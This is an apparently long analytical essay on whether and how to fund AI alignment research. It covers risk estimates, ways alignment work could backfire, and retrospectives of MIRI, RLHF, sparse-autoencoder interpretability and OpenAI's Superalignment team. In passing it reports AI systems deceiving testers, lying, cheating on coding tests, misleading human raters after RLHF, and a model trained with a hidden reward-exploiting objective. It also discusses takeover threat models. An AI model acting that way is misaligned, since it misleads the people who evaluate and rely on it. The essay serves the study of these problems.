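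David Dalrymple ("davidad"), a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has also become more optimistic. Transformer reports that in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if nobody makes further progress on alignment. He explains why in a conversation with Gabriel Alfour (davidad and Alfour, *Dialogue*). He used to see AlphaZero, which mastered board games without learning anything about morality, as strong evidence that an AI could be a brilliant strategist with no moral understanding. He still thinks such an AI is possible, but he now believes that the most efficient way to build a capable AI involves it learning nearly all human concepts, including what it means to be good, and that this makes alignment much easier.

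Some of Dalrymple's evidence will be hard for other people to check, because he says his confidence returned because he talked to language models about the idea. Alfour objects that models regularly lie to him and contradict themselves on moral questions depending on the prompt, and that long conversations with a model also change the person having them. Dalrymple agrees that models often deceive their users, and compares them to a student who understands calculus but still makes mistakes in the exam.

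In Vals and davidad, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, Dalrymple still calls the remaining risk unacceptable and worth more effort, and he recommends work on formally verified software and interpretability tools, among other things. His new estimate makes research that removes a given share of the risk about one-seventh as valuable as before. That could push an agenda below a funder's threshold, but a 5 percent risk was enough for Jones's first billion dollars to pass the earlier check on cost per life.

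In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike replies that alignment being solvable doesn't mean it has been solved. Models improved because people worked on them. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived testers at record rates, and Anthropic removed most of that behaviour before release. Leike adds that it would be fairly easy to make an equally capable but evil version of Claude, so good behaviour depends on developers' continued efforts.

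*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models are becoming better aligned, but not by enough to match the rising stakes. If each generation misbehaves half as often as the last, but each failure does three times as much damage because people trust the model with more, expected damage rises by 50 percent a generation. After four generations it is about five times as high, although every measure of alignment has improved.

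### How alignment research could do harm

Safety research can have capabilities externalities, meaning that it makes AI more powerful. "Capability" can refer to what a system is able to do or to how well people can get it to do what they want. Alignment research improves the second almost by definition, which makes products more useful and attracts investment. It can also improve the first, since a system that infers people's wishes from examples may need a detailed understanding of human psychology, which it could use for many other tasks. Critics object to RLHF on these grounds, although people disagree about how much it sped up AI.

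If alignment takes a certain amount of work, the amount researchers finish before dangerous systems arrive is their pace multiplied by the time left. An agenda that raises the pace by 5 percent and shortens the time by 2 percent is still useful, because 1.05 × 0.98 is about 1.03. If it shortens the time by 6 percent, researchers finish slightly less than they would have without it. Most agendas probably do more good than harm by this measure, and easily, because companies spend far more on making AI powerful than anyone spends on alignment. Work that adds 5 percent to alignment research is therefore likely to add a tiny fraction of a percent to the rest of AI development. The exceptions are findings that make a new product possible or suggest a better way to train models. A funder can look for them by asking whether an AI company would pay for the result and how the company would use it.

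A different argument concerns deployment, and it applies even to research that teaches nobody how to build a stronger model.

1. Companies sometimes hold back a dangerous system, either because its failures would make it unprofitable or because the people in charge don't want to die. Nobody would buy a cleaning robot that occasionally killed babies.
2. Companies accept more risk than is good for everyone, because they receive much of the benefit and most of the harm would fall on other people.
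3. Safety research lowers the risk, or people's impression of it, to a level that the company accepts.
4. The company releases a system that it would otherwise have held back, and the remaining risk is still too high for everyone else.

Suppose a system has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if released, and its company accepts any risk below 10 percent. Alignment research then cuts the risk to 9 percent, so the company releases the system. If the company would never have released the unimproved system, the research has raised the chance of catastrophe from zero to 9 percent. If the company would have released it anyway, the research has lowered the chance from 15 to 9 percent. The research therefore does more harm than good if there was more than a 40 percent chance that the company would have held the system back permanently. That 40 percent excludes the chance that the company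 would have waited a year and then released the system unimproved.

There is little evidence about how likely a company is to release a dangerously misaligned model. Leike recalls that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on coding tests, that OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and that xAI's Grok 4 called itself "MechaHitler". Faults like these evidently don't keep models off the market, but they were mostly embarrassing rather than catastrophic, and a company might behave differently if it believed a system could kill its staff.

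The argument is strongest if safety is all or nothing and alignment is very hard. A modest amount of research then adds almost nothing to the chance of success but makes the early systems good enough to sell. The argument is weakest if failures vary in severity, because each improvement then reduces the damage even from a system that nobody should have released.

The deployment argument also suggests that donors should avoid paying to fix faults that companies would fix anyway, because the grants may only free the companies' money for making models more capable. A single company has less reason to fund theory about advanced agents in general, because its rivals could use it too. A grant for theory is therefore more likely to add work that nobody else would have done. The theory could still do harm if it solved the last problem keeping a nearly general system off the market.

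Stephen Casper, a computer scientist about to join the Harvard Kennedy School as a professor of public policy, told the podcaster Liron Shapira in 2026 that he would like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He also said he supports a pause in AI development. He puts the chance of doom at 5 to 10 percent and is relatively unworried about a rogue superintelligence. He worries more that a handful of companies will have extremely powerful AI while the public grows weak by comparison. For someone with that fear, a system that reliably obeys its creators is not reassuring, and it may be worse than an unreliable one because its creators can use it with more confidence.

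In 2022 and 2023, Casper came to think that the world lacks good governance more than technical tools. But he still spends about half his effort on technical work, mainly on keeping openly downloadable models safe when someone retrains them on harmful data. He therefore objects to only one kind of safety research. He says he might move to governance entirely if the field makes such models about ten times more resistant to tampering.

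*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists five routes to catastrophe that lend some support to the case against funding more alignment research. Misaligned AI seizes power in only one of them. In two others the systems are aligned, but someone uses them to dominate the world, or competition pushes people to hand over control gradually. The remaining two are a preventive war and a series of disruptions that ends in collapse.

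Whether Casper's conclusion follows depends on the relative size of these risks. In a conversation on Redwood Research's blog, its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, puts the chance of takeover by misaligned AI at about 35 percent and the chance of any catastrophe, including seizures of power by people, at about 50 percent. That leaves about 15 points for the other risks. On these figures, alignment research that cut the risk of takeover by a tenth would do net harm only if it raised the other risks by almost a quarter of their size. For someone who puts takeover at 5 percent and the other risks at 20 percent, raising the other risks by 2.5 percent of their size would be enough. Casper and his critics could therefore disagree about funding alignment research even if they agreed about its effects.

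### When the sign is uncertain

Funders are used to not knowing how much good a project will do. The arguments above add doubt about whether it will do good or harm. For example, an agenda might have a 10 percent chance of changing the risk at all, with any change worth either 100 units of good or 100 units of harm.

| Chance that an effect, if there is one, is good | Expected value | Value to someone averse to doing harm |
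|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 8 | −1.2 |
| 70% | 4 | −5.4 |
| 50% | 0 | −9.5 |
| 40% | −2 | −11.5 |

An agenda valued at 8 units would still be worth 0.8 if the size of its effect had been overestimated tenfold, but it could be worth nothing or have negative value if the chance that the effect is good had been overestimated.

The last column uses a standard way of representing risk aversion. Start from the worst outcome, then add each improvement on it, weighted by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. With a 70 percent chance that any effect is good, the agenda has a 3 percent chance of harm and a 7 percent chance of good, so its value is

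$$-100 + 100 \times 0.97^2 + 100 \times 0.07^2 \approx -5.4$$

Squaring hardly changes a probability near 1 but makes a small one much smaller, so the unlikely gain almost disappears while the unlikely loss counts about twice as much. In this example, the agenda is worth funding only if less than about 5 percent of its possible effects are harmful.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, includes the possibility that a project backfires in its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model. The model also recalculates each estimate under several kinds of risk aversion. For its generic example of a very large project against AI misalignment, nearly all the risk-adjusted estimates are negative. The inputs are placeholders, so the exact figures mean little, but the result shows that a small chance of backfiring can matter a great deal to a cautious funder.

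The table describes a funder who is averse to making a bad difference, but a funder might instead be averse to the world turning out badly, whoever is responsible. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80 percent and 100 units stand for one percentage point, so the agenda worth 4 units raises the chance to 80.04 percent. We can represent the second kind of aversion by squaring the two chances, which gives 0.6400 and 0.6406. This gain is 1.6 times as large as the unsquared one, so the second funder values the agenda more than a risk-neutral funder does. If the only thing at stake is whether the catastrophe happens, this approach never gives a negative value to a project that makes it less likely overall. I find the second attitude easier to defend for a funder who cares about the people at risk, since it makes no difference to them whose grant was responsible.

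*Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* questions whether safety work does more good than harm. Open Philanthropy's early support for OpenAI, for example, may have increased the danger by helping to establish a company that now builds frontier models. Even preventing extinction could have bad results, such as the spread of factory farming to other planets. The essay recommends spreading effort over several causes and moral views. A commenter pointed out that this advice suits someone who thinks safety work is slightly more likely to do good than harm, but not someone who has no idea either way, because that person has no reason to give the cause any share of their effort. The author admitted to being closer to having no idea and to leaning towards causes with shorter chains of consequences, but accepted that doing nothing also has consequences.

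A general worry that alignment research could backfire gives a funder little guidance, because unforeseen consequences could make any grant harmful and could equally make it harmful to refuse one. A specific route to harm is more informative, such as a company holding back a product that it would release once somebody solved a particular problem. Some people would keep funding doubtful research because a programme is easier to stop than to start, but the experts best placed to judge when a programme should end are often the people it employs.

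### Too little time

MIRI, which had spent most of its history on technical research, announced in January 2024 that it would put policy and public communication first. Its leaders had concluded that alignment research, their own included, was very unlikely to succeed before companies built systems smarter than people. They also thought the public and politicians had become much more willing to listen since ChatGPT's release. MIRI's new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human systems until people understood them far better. It kept some technical research, but expected little from it unless governments gave the field more time.

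Cotton-Barratt's model of unknown difficulty can make this reasoning precise. Soares had guessed that the necessary research would take a century at the past pace. If the time required at the present pace is distributed log-uniformly between 10 and 1,000 years, the median is a century. The table gives the chance, under this assumption, of finishing before dangerous systems arrive.

| | Dangerous systems in 5 years | Dangerous systems in 20 years |
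|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 15% |
| Research goes twice as fast | 0% | 30% |
| Development takes twice as long | 0% | 30% |
| Both | 15% | 45% |

If dangerous systems are five years away, extra research alone achieves nothing, which is close to MIRI's position. A five-year delay alone also achieves nothing, but the two together give a 15 percent chance of success. With twenty years left, either one helps on its own. A long delay can do more than a large budget, because a treaty that held for fifty years would give a 35 percent chance at the present pace of research, whereas hiring more people is unlikely to make research ten times faster. But a delay without research leaves the chance at zero. MIRI's argument is therefore a good reason to move the next dollar to policy, but a poor reason to end alignment research.

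The model assumes that a year of delay gives researchers a full year of alignment progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the opposing view that alignment progress comes mostly from progress in frontier AI. Stronger models give researchers better systems to study, and may also do some of the research themselves. If so, slowing AI would also slow alignment research, though it would probably slow theory less, since theory doesn't need the newest models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum nevertheless argue that racing would undermine safety research, because countries and companies would give up caution to stay ahead.

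People also disagree about whether a slowdown is achievable. Dalrymple favoured international governance in 2023 and spoke for it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. He told Vals that he now sees little hope for it, because politicians have lost interest and the spread of openly downloadable models looks unavoidable. He thinks pausing in 2023 would have been better, but that a pause now would be exceptionally dangerous, because openly downloadable models are close to dangerous abilities and the world needs aligned AI to defend itself. If he is right, moving money from research to campaigning for a pause might achieve very little.

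Greenblatt disagrees that effort makes no difference, writing, "It seems to me like risk is very elastic to how much people try" (quoted in Transformer). Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent under his most ambitious plan, which requires international coordination and heavy investment in safety, and at 75 percent if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. These are one researcher's judgements, and the 68-point gap reflects political will and extra time as well as research. Still, if research accounted for only a tenth of the gap, it would lower the risk by almost 7 points, about as much as the total risk Dalrymple thinks remains.

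He recommends concentrating on the less ambitious plans, in which companies give safety limited support and their staff and leaders matter most. In his Plan D, a small team inside a company tries to use a limited share of its computing power to get useful research out of AI systems and prepare to hand the work over to them safely. Research done beforehand would give such a team methods to use even if no government agreed to slow AI development.

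*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* guesses that the alignment field has done 10 to 20 percent of the necessary work, and judges the problem to be harder than making steam engines safe but probably easier than the Apollo programme. The field isn't on course to finish by the time the paper expects superintelligence to arrive, so the paper proposes both more than doubling the field's growth rate and gaining extra time if possible. Faster growth takes years to produce finished research, so the two proposals depend on each other most if superintelligence is close.

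## What past agendas promised and what they delivered

Every argument for or against funding an agenda relies on a forecast of what the research will achieve. Four agendas have good enough records to compare forecasts with results: agent foundations at MIRI, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), interpretability based on sparse autoencoders, and OpenAI's Superalignment team. The comparison also requires guessing what would have happened without the work.

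### Agent foundations at MIRI

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein set out six research topics for MIRI. One was logical uncertainty, or how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has time to prove or disprove. Another was how a system could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. They called the topics tractable, meaning the open problems were concrete and researchers could make progress on them immediately. They expected the results to make aligned systems easier to design, whether smarter-than-human AI was ten years away or a hundred.

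Their definition of tractability is much easier to meet than the one 80,000 Hours uses, which measures how much of the problem extra resources would solve. A topic is fully tractable by their definition if theorists can start proving theorems straight away, but it is hardly tractable by the 80,000 Hours definition if those theorems bring aligned systems no closer.

#### The 2016 review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried to assess the progress of MIRI, which had spent $1.65 million the year before. MIRI submitted five results from the past 18 months, mostly by newer staff, because Open Philanthropy wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. Eight outside academics and four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed the work. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand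 the agenda.

The foundation concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research the foundation might support. By the foundation's summary, its advisers thought the five results were roughly what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was unlikely to help if transformative AI (AI that changes the world on a very large scale) arrived within 20 years through deep learning.

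The referees rated one paper much higher than the others. It dealt with a program that may install a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. Each new version must be able to do the same for its own successor. Gödel's incompleteness theorems make this difficult, because a logical system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so no version can fully verify a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a tool that allows a program to go through $n$ rounds of such checks, with each successor able to go through one fewer. Each extra round requires a stronger mathematical assumption.

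Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes the reports on this paper. The outside referee called the results an important milestone and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The referee also noted that nobody had yet tried the method on a real program that updates itself. One adviser rated the work about as promising as other safety research. Another said it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual. This adviser expected AI systems to reason mainly by rules of thumb and therefore never to meet this obstacle. The reviewers disagreed with MIRI far more about the importance of the problem than about the quality of the paper.

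Before the reviews, Soares wrote down how he expected the outside referees to react. His predictions appear in an appendix to *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016). The last column gives the foundation's summary of its inside and outside reviewers' reactions.

| Paper | Good | Indifferent | Bad | What the reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-checking programs | 10% | 65% | 25% | Technically impressive |
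| Optimal predictors | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
| Inductive coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Competent but unimpressive |
| Asymptotic convergence | 8% | 57% | 35% | Competent but unimpressive |

He was right to expect a lukewarm response overall, and the one clear success went to a paper he had given a one in ten chance. MIRI had also told the foundation that referees would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, since they wouldn't have time to understand what the work was for. Yudkowsky added that any technique that ends up in a safe AI will probably have a core so simple that reviewers will think they could have come up with it themselves. Both points may be right, but if the reviews would have been much the same with or without real progress, they are weak evidence against the agenda, and outsiders lose one of the few ways they could have recognised MIRI's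 success.

Soares also explained why reviewing the papers one at a time undervalued them. The inductive coherence paper gave a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that are consistent with the logical relations between them. For example, two claims that can't both be true never get probabilities that add up to more than 1. The asymptotic convergence paper gave a way to learn from patterns. After seeing many digits of π, a reasoner should think a distant digit is as likely to be a 3 as a 5, even without a proof that the digits are evenly distributed. Soares found neither paper compelling by itself. The simple methods for the two tasks were hard to combine, but trying to combine them led to a much more general theory called logical induction.

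Peirce allowed for cases like this when he wrote that two kinds of knowledge may be useful only together. But in 2016 logical induction was the confidential fifth result, which only Dewey and Christiano reviewed and no outside referee saw.

After the review, Open Philanthropy was still very unsure how much to give MIRI. It thought one could argue for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and it gave $500,000, mostly for reasons that had little to do with the theorems. It thought that MIRI had helped draw attention to alignment when hardly anyone else was writing about it, and that the institute brought new people into the field. It also admitted that qualified judges were hard to find, and the ones it found had their own research interests. Christiano and Amodei went on to co-write the paper that launched RLHF, and Olah became a leading interpretability researcher. They may have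 preferred other approaches because those were better, or because they understood them. The foundation reported that Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

#### The larger grants and the new directions

A year later the foundation gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, close to the $1.5 million a year it had refused in 2016. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) attributes the change largely to a very positive review of logical induction by one outstanding machine learning researcher. The foundation remained sceptical on balance, but it now saw a much stronger case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in the area, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

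This is hits-based reasoning, and the decision depended heavily on one person's opinion. A dozen reviewers and 100 hours of a programme officer's time had led to a grant of $500,000, and one further review helped to more than double the yearly amount. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records another $2.65 million over two years, bringing the three awards to about $6.9 million.

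By then MIRI's main interest had moved to a set of more practical projects, begun in 2017, that aimed to replace gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, with a method that would be easier to understand and align. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) argued explicitly that this work was tractable. He said that MIRI could now turn the work of good engineers into research progress, whereas it had previously known how to use only an unusual kind of mathematician. He also cited the institute's record, including logical induction and several theories of rational choice, as a reason to expect more progress. None of the team expected the research to fail soon, and some hoped it would open a way to attack all the basic alignment problems. MIRI decided not to publish the technical details.

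In 2018 MIRI was planning a budget of $4.4 to $5.5 million (MIRI 2018), and in 2020 it spent more than $7.4 million, over four times its 2015 total. At the end of 2020, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. One reason was that they thought they were moving too slowly to finish before advanced AI arrived.

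Soares was describing the projects begun in 2017, though people sometimes read this as MIRI's verdict on agent foundations. Work on agent foundations continued, and MIRI named two examples as its most interesting public research of the year. Cartesian frames describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and the world. Infra-Bayesianism deals with reasoning when none of the reasoner's hypotheses is exactly true.

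Soares said he didn't know whether the 2017 projects had failed because MIRI carried them out badly, because the subject was too hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong. The explanation matters to a funder, who would have reason to back another team with the same idea if the execution was bad, but to stop if the theory was wrong. Outsiders couldn't tell which explanation was right because the work was secret. The projects did at least end within about four years, which is short for theoretical research, and MIRI said publicly that it had lost hope in them.

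MIRI closed its agent foundations team in 2024 as part of its shift to policy. Abram Demski, one of the researchers, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that the decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and that a month after losing his job he had not yet found funding to continue.

#### What the money bought

In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee giving a personal opinion called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. This claim concerns the team's influence on other thinkers, and nobody has shown that the theorems have made a deployed AI system safer. The advisers' main doubt also looks stronger than it did in 2016, because half of their 20 years have passed and companies build all the leading systems with deep learning.

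Without MIRI, most of this mathematics would probably have appeared much later or not at all. The referee who counted 20 qualified people also said that universities direct most of the relevant training towards more fashionable topics. So MIRI deserves much of the credit for the work, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. MIRI's effect on people may have been larger. Hubinger, whose worries about long-horizon training appeared earlier, was a researcher at MIRI in 2020, when he compared 11 proposals for using existing machine learning methods to build safe advanced AI.

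### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF is the opposite case, since it reached hundreds of millions of users and its backers' main difficulty is to show that they made much difference. The agenda began with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike, Amodei and three colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. Many goals are easy to recognise and hard to write down as a formula. The team therefore showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated agent and asked which was better. A neural network learned a reward function $r$ that would explain the choices, on the assumption that the chance of preferring clip $A$ to clip $B$ is

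$$Pr(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

where $r(A)$ is the total reward that the network assigns to clip $A$. If $r(A)$ is 2 and $r(B)$ is 1, the model expects a person to choose $A$ about 73 percent of the time. The agent then trained to earn as much of the learned reward as possible, while people went on comparing new clips.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" claimed that people could teach an agent complicated behaviour with little effort by comparing short clips of what it did, and the experiments supported this. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. In Atari games and simulated movement tasks, people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of what the agent did. OpenAI's announcement also described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and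 the camera, which the people comparing clips rewarded because it looked like grasping.

OpenAI began applying reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to language models in 2019, and later used it to make GPT-3 better at following instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported that people preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. About 40 contractors supplied the demonstrations and comparisons used in training. Fine-tuning the largest model took less than 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3 originally. The new models were more truthful and somewhat less toxic, but no less biased. OpenAI used a similar process to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, and other companies soon used RLHF for their assistants.

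Judged by its stated aim, this agenda is one of the most successful in AI safety. But supporters and critics disagree about whether it made the world safer, largely because they disagree about what would have happened without it.

Christiano defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He had seen RLHF as the simplest realistic way to train a model on what people want, and as a necessary step before studying harder problems, such as how to supervise work that people can't evaluate unaided. He thought the research had little effect on the pace of AI, because imitating good examples of dialogue would have produced something much like ChatGPT, and companies had strong commercial reasons to adopt RLHF before long. He also argued that keeping models awkward to use would only have hidden their abilities for a while and led to a more sudden jump later. He did not claim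 that all further progress on RLHF is progress on alignment.

The 2022 experiments partly support him. People preferred GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt to GPT-3 without one, preferred it more after training on human demonstrations, and preferred it most after RLHF. Imitation would therefore have achieved some of the gain, but not all of it. The larger disagreement is about ChatGPT's effect on investment. Critics point out that its success led rival companies to speed up their own releases and attracted billions of dollars to the industry. If RLHF made this happen a few weeks sooner, it did little harm to safety, but if it made it happen two years sooner, the harm could exceed all the good the method has done for alignment. Nobody has a good way to measure how much sooner it happened.

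Christiano's defence also weakens the case for the agenda. If companies would soon have adopted RLHF anyway, the research did little either to speed up AI or to make early chatbots better behaved. Its remaining benefit is the head start it gave researchers who wanted to study RLHF's failures.

Other critics ask whether RLHF will work on more capable systems. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Casper and colleagues separated the difficulties that better versions of RLHF could fix from those that need another method. The second group includes people's inability to tell good answers from bad ones. Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by giving people a few minutes per question to judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. Afterwards people approved of the answers more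 often, but the model was no better at the tasks. This resembles the case of the robot hand that only appeared to the camera to grasp an object, but it is harder to notice. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percent on questions about long texts and by 18.3 percent on programming problems.

### Interpretability and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability is difficult partly because a single artificial neuron often responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to rewrite the model's internal activity as a short list of meaningful features. If $x$ is the list of numbers that represents the activity at one point in the model, the autoencoder looks for an approximation

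$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where each $d_i$ is a fixed direction that should correspond to one concept, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that concept is present, and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features at once, so for any given input nearly all the $f_i(x)$ are zero.

Hopes for the method rose quickly. In October 2023 Anthropic's researchers split the 512 neurons of a very small model into more than 4,000 features, most of them easier to interpret than the neurons. In May 2024 they extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model described itself as the bridge. They also found features connected with deception and dangerous code, which suggested that developers might one day monitor a model for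 bad intentions.

Autoencoder research received substantial resources by the standards of safety research. Google DeepMind trained more than 400 autoencoders for Gemma Scope, which it released free to outside researchers in 2024. Training them took about 15 percent as much computing as training the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Even very large autoencoders lost a good deal of information. When OpenAI replaced part of GPT-4's activity with the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature autoencoder, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the computing.

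#### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*. The team tested whether sparse autoencoder features helped with a useful task, detecting harmful intent in user prompts. It tested the detectors on the kind of prompts it had trained them on and on unfamiliar ones, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

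| Detector | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw activity | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One autoencoder feature | Poor | Poor |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Good | Clearly worse than the probe |

A linear probe, one of the simplest tools in machine learning, compares a weighted sum of a model's internal activations with a threshold. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed about half of the performance gap between them and the linear probe, but the probe still performed better. Probes trained on the autoencoders' reconstructions also did worse than probes trained on the original activations, so the autoencoders were probably discarding some of the information the task needed. The team decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority.

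That result came from one task at one company, but an outside group reached a similar conclusion the same year. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues tested autoencoders on 113 classification datasets. The autoencoders sometimes performed better than standard methods, but adding them to a set of those methods did not consistently improve results. Both tests put autoencoders at a disadvantage because the researchers knew in advance what they were looking for. Autoencoders may be more useful for finding things nobody has thought to look for.

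In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit known errors in the systems that score AI answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders among other tools. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. Finding a fault that someone else has planted is close to the goal that Hendrycks and Woodside said in 2022 the field had missed. However, the experiment doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

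#### The pragmatic programme and the 2027 target

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's team gave up the aim of near-complete reverse-engineering of models. It proposed that researchers start with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a task on which they can measure progress, and try the simplest method first, using a complicated one only if it does better. If the team had followed this rule in 2023, it would have compared autoencoders with linear probes before putting so much work into them. This is close to Steinhardt's advice to test early whatever is most likely to fail.

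The rule also favours methods that already beat a simple alternative on a well-defined task. OpenAI researchers meanwhile tried the more ambitious approach. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small models in which nearly all the connections are zero, so that people can trace how the rest carry out a task. These models are far less efficient than ordinary ones and would fail an early test of usefulness, regardless of what researchers may eventually learn from them.

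Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, made a much more specific promise in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. As of October 2026, that deadline is between three and fifteen months away, depending on whether it means the beginning or end of the year. Whether Anthropic meets it will also be open to argument, because nobody can tell whether a method detects "most" problems without knowing how many the model has. Researchers know this for a model organism because they planted its faults. For a commercial model, they know only the problems that they or its users have found, so a high detection rate on planted faults would be good news but would not by itself meet the target.

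In 2026, the field therefore has tools that help in audits and a public deadline that is close, but no agreement on how complete an understanding to aim for. Sparse autoencoders would probably exist regardless of who had funded them, since an independent group that included Hoagy Cunningham published the same basic idea for language models a month before Anthropic did. Safety funding and company support mainly changed the scale of the work, and perhaps how quickly researchers learned the method's limits.

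### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI made the boldest of these promises in July 2023, when it set up a team under Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, then run it at a very large scale.

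OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining staff to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). By August, several others had left, including Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and John Schulman, one of the company's founders. The journalist Jeremy Kahn had reported in May, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI never provided the promised computing power and repeatedly turned down the team's requests for it. Leike also said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

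The team still produced useful research. Its main paper, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (Burns and colleagues, 2023), introduced the performance gap recovered measure described earlier. When a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on a set of language tasks, simple training recovered about 25 percent of the performance gap. Adding a term to the training objective that encouraged the stronger model to favor its own confident answers raised this to nearly 80 percent. The method did poorly on the models that score ChatGPT's answers during training, a task closer to what a developer would need it for. OpenAI also announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers, and after the team disbanded, it published the work on GPT-4's features that the team had begun.

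OpenAI missed the goal by a wide margin, but this is weak evidence about whether the goal was tractable, because the team never had the four years and probably never had the computing. It is better evidence of a risk that estimates of tractability usually leave out, which is that the promised resources won't arrive or won't last. Suppose an agenda has a 30 percent chance of success with the resources its backers describe and almost none without them. If there is a 40 percent chance that the resources arrive and stay, the chance of success is about 12 percent. For agendas inside companies, whose managers can change their minds in a week, the chance of getting and keeping the resources may matter more than the chance of success with them.

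Much of the work would have happened in some form without the team, and it continued after the team ended. Leike moved to Anthropic within weeks, and automated alignment research has since become a common goal. The company's promise may have mattered most as a statement that the problem was real and urgent.

### Retrospectives of grants

Famous agendas are a poor sample of what safety funding usually produces, since most grants are small and get little attention afterwards. A few people have tried to review grants or organisations systematically. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review* compared each organisation's 2017 output with its budget to roughly estimate average cost-effectiveness, then considered what might make additional funding more or less useful. The method favours mature organisations over new ones, which the reviewer thought was correct, and it depends on one person's judgement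 of which papers matter.

Nuño Sempere, an independent researcher, reviewed 23 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund made in 2018 and 2019. He judged that about half went as well as expected or better and about a quarter disappointed. He found too little information to judge the rest, so the success rate could be anywhere from about half to about three-quarters. Going as expected is also a modest standard, because the fund expects most of its grants to achieve little.

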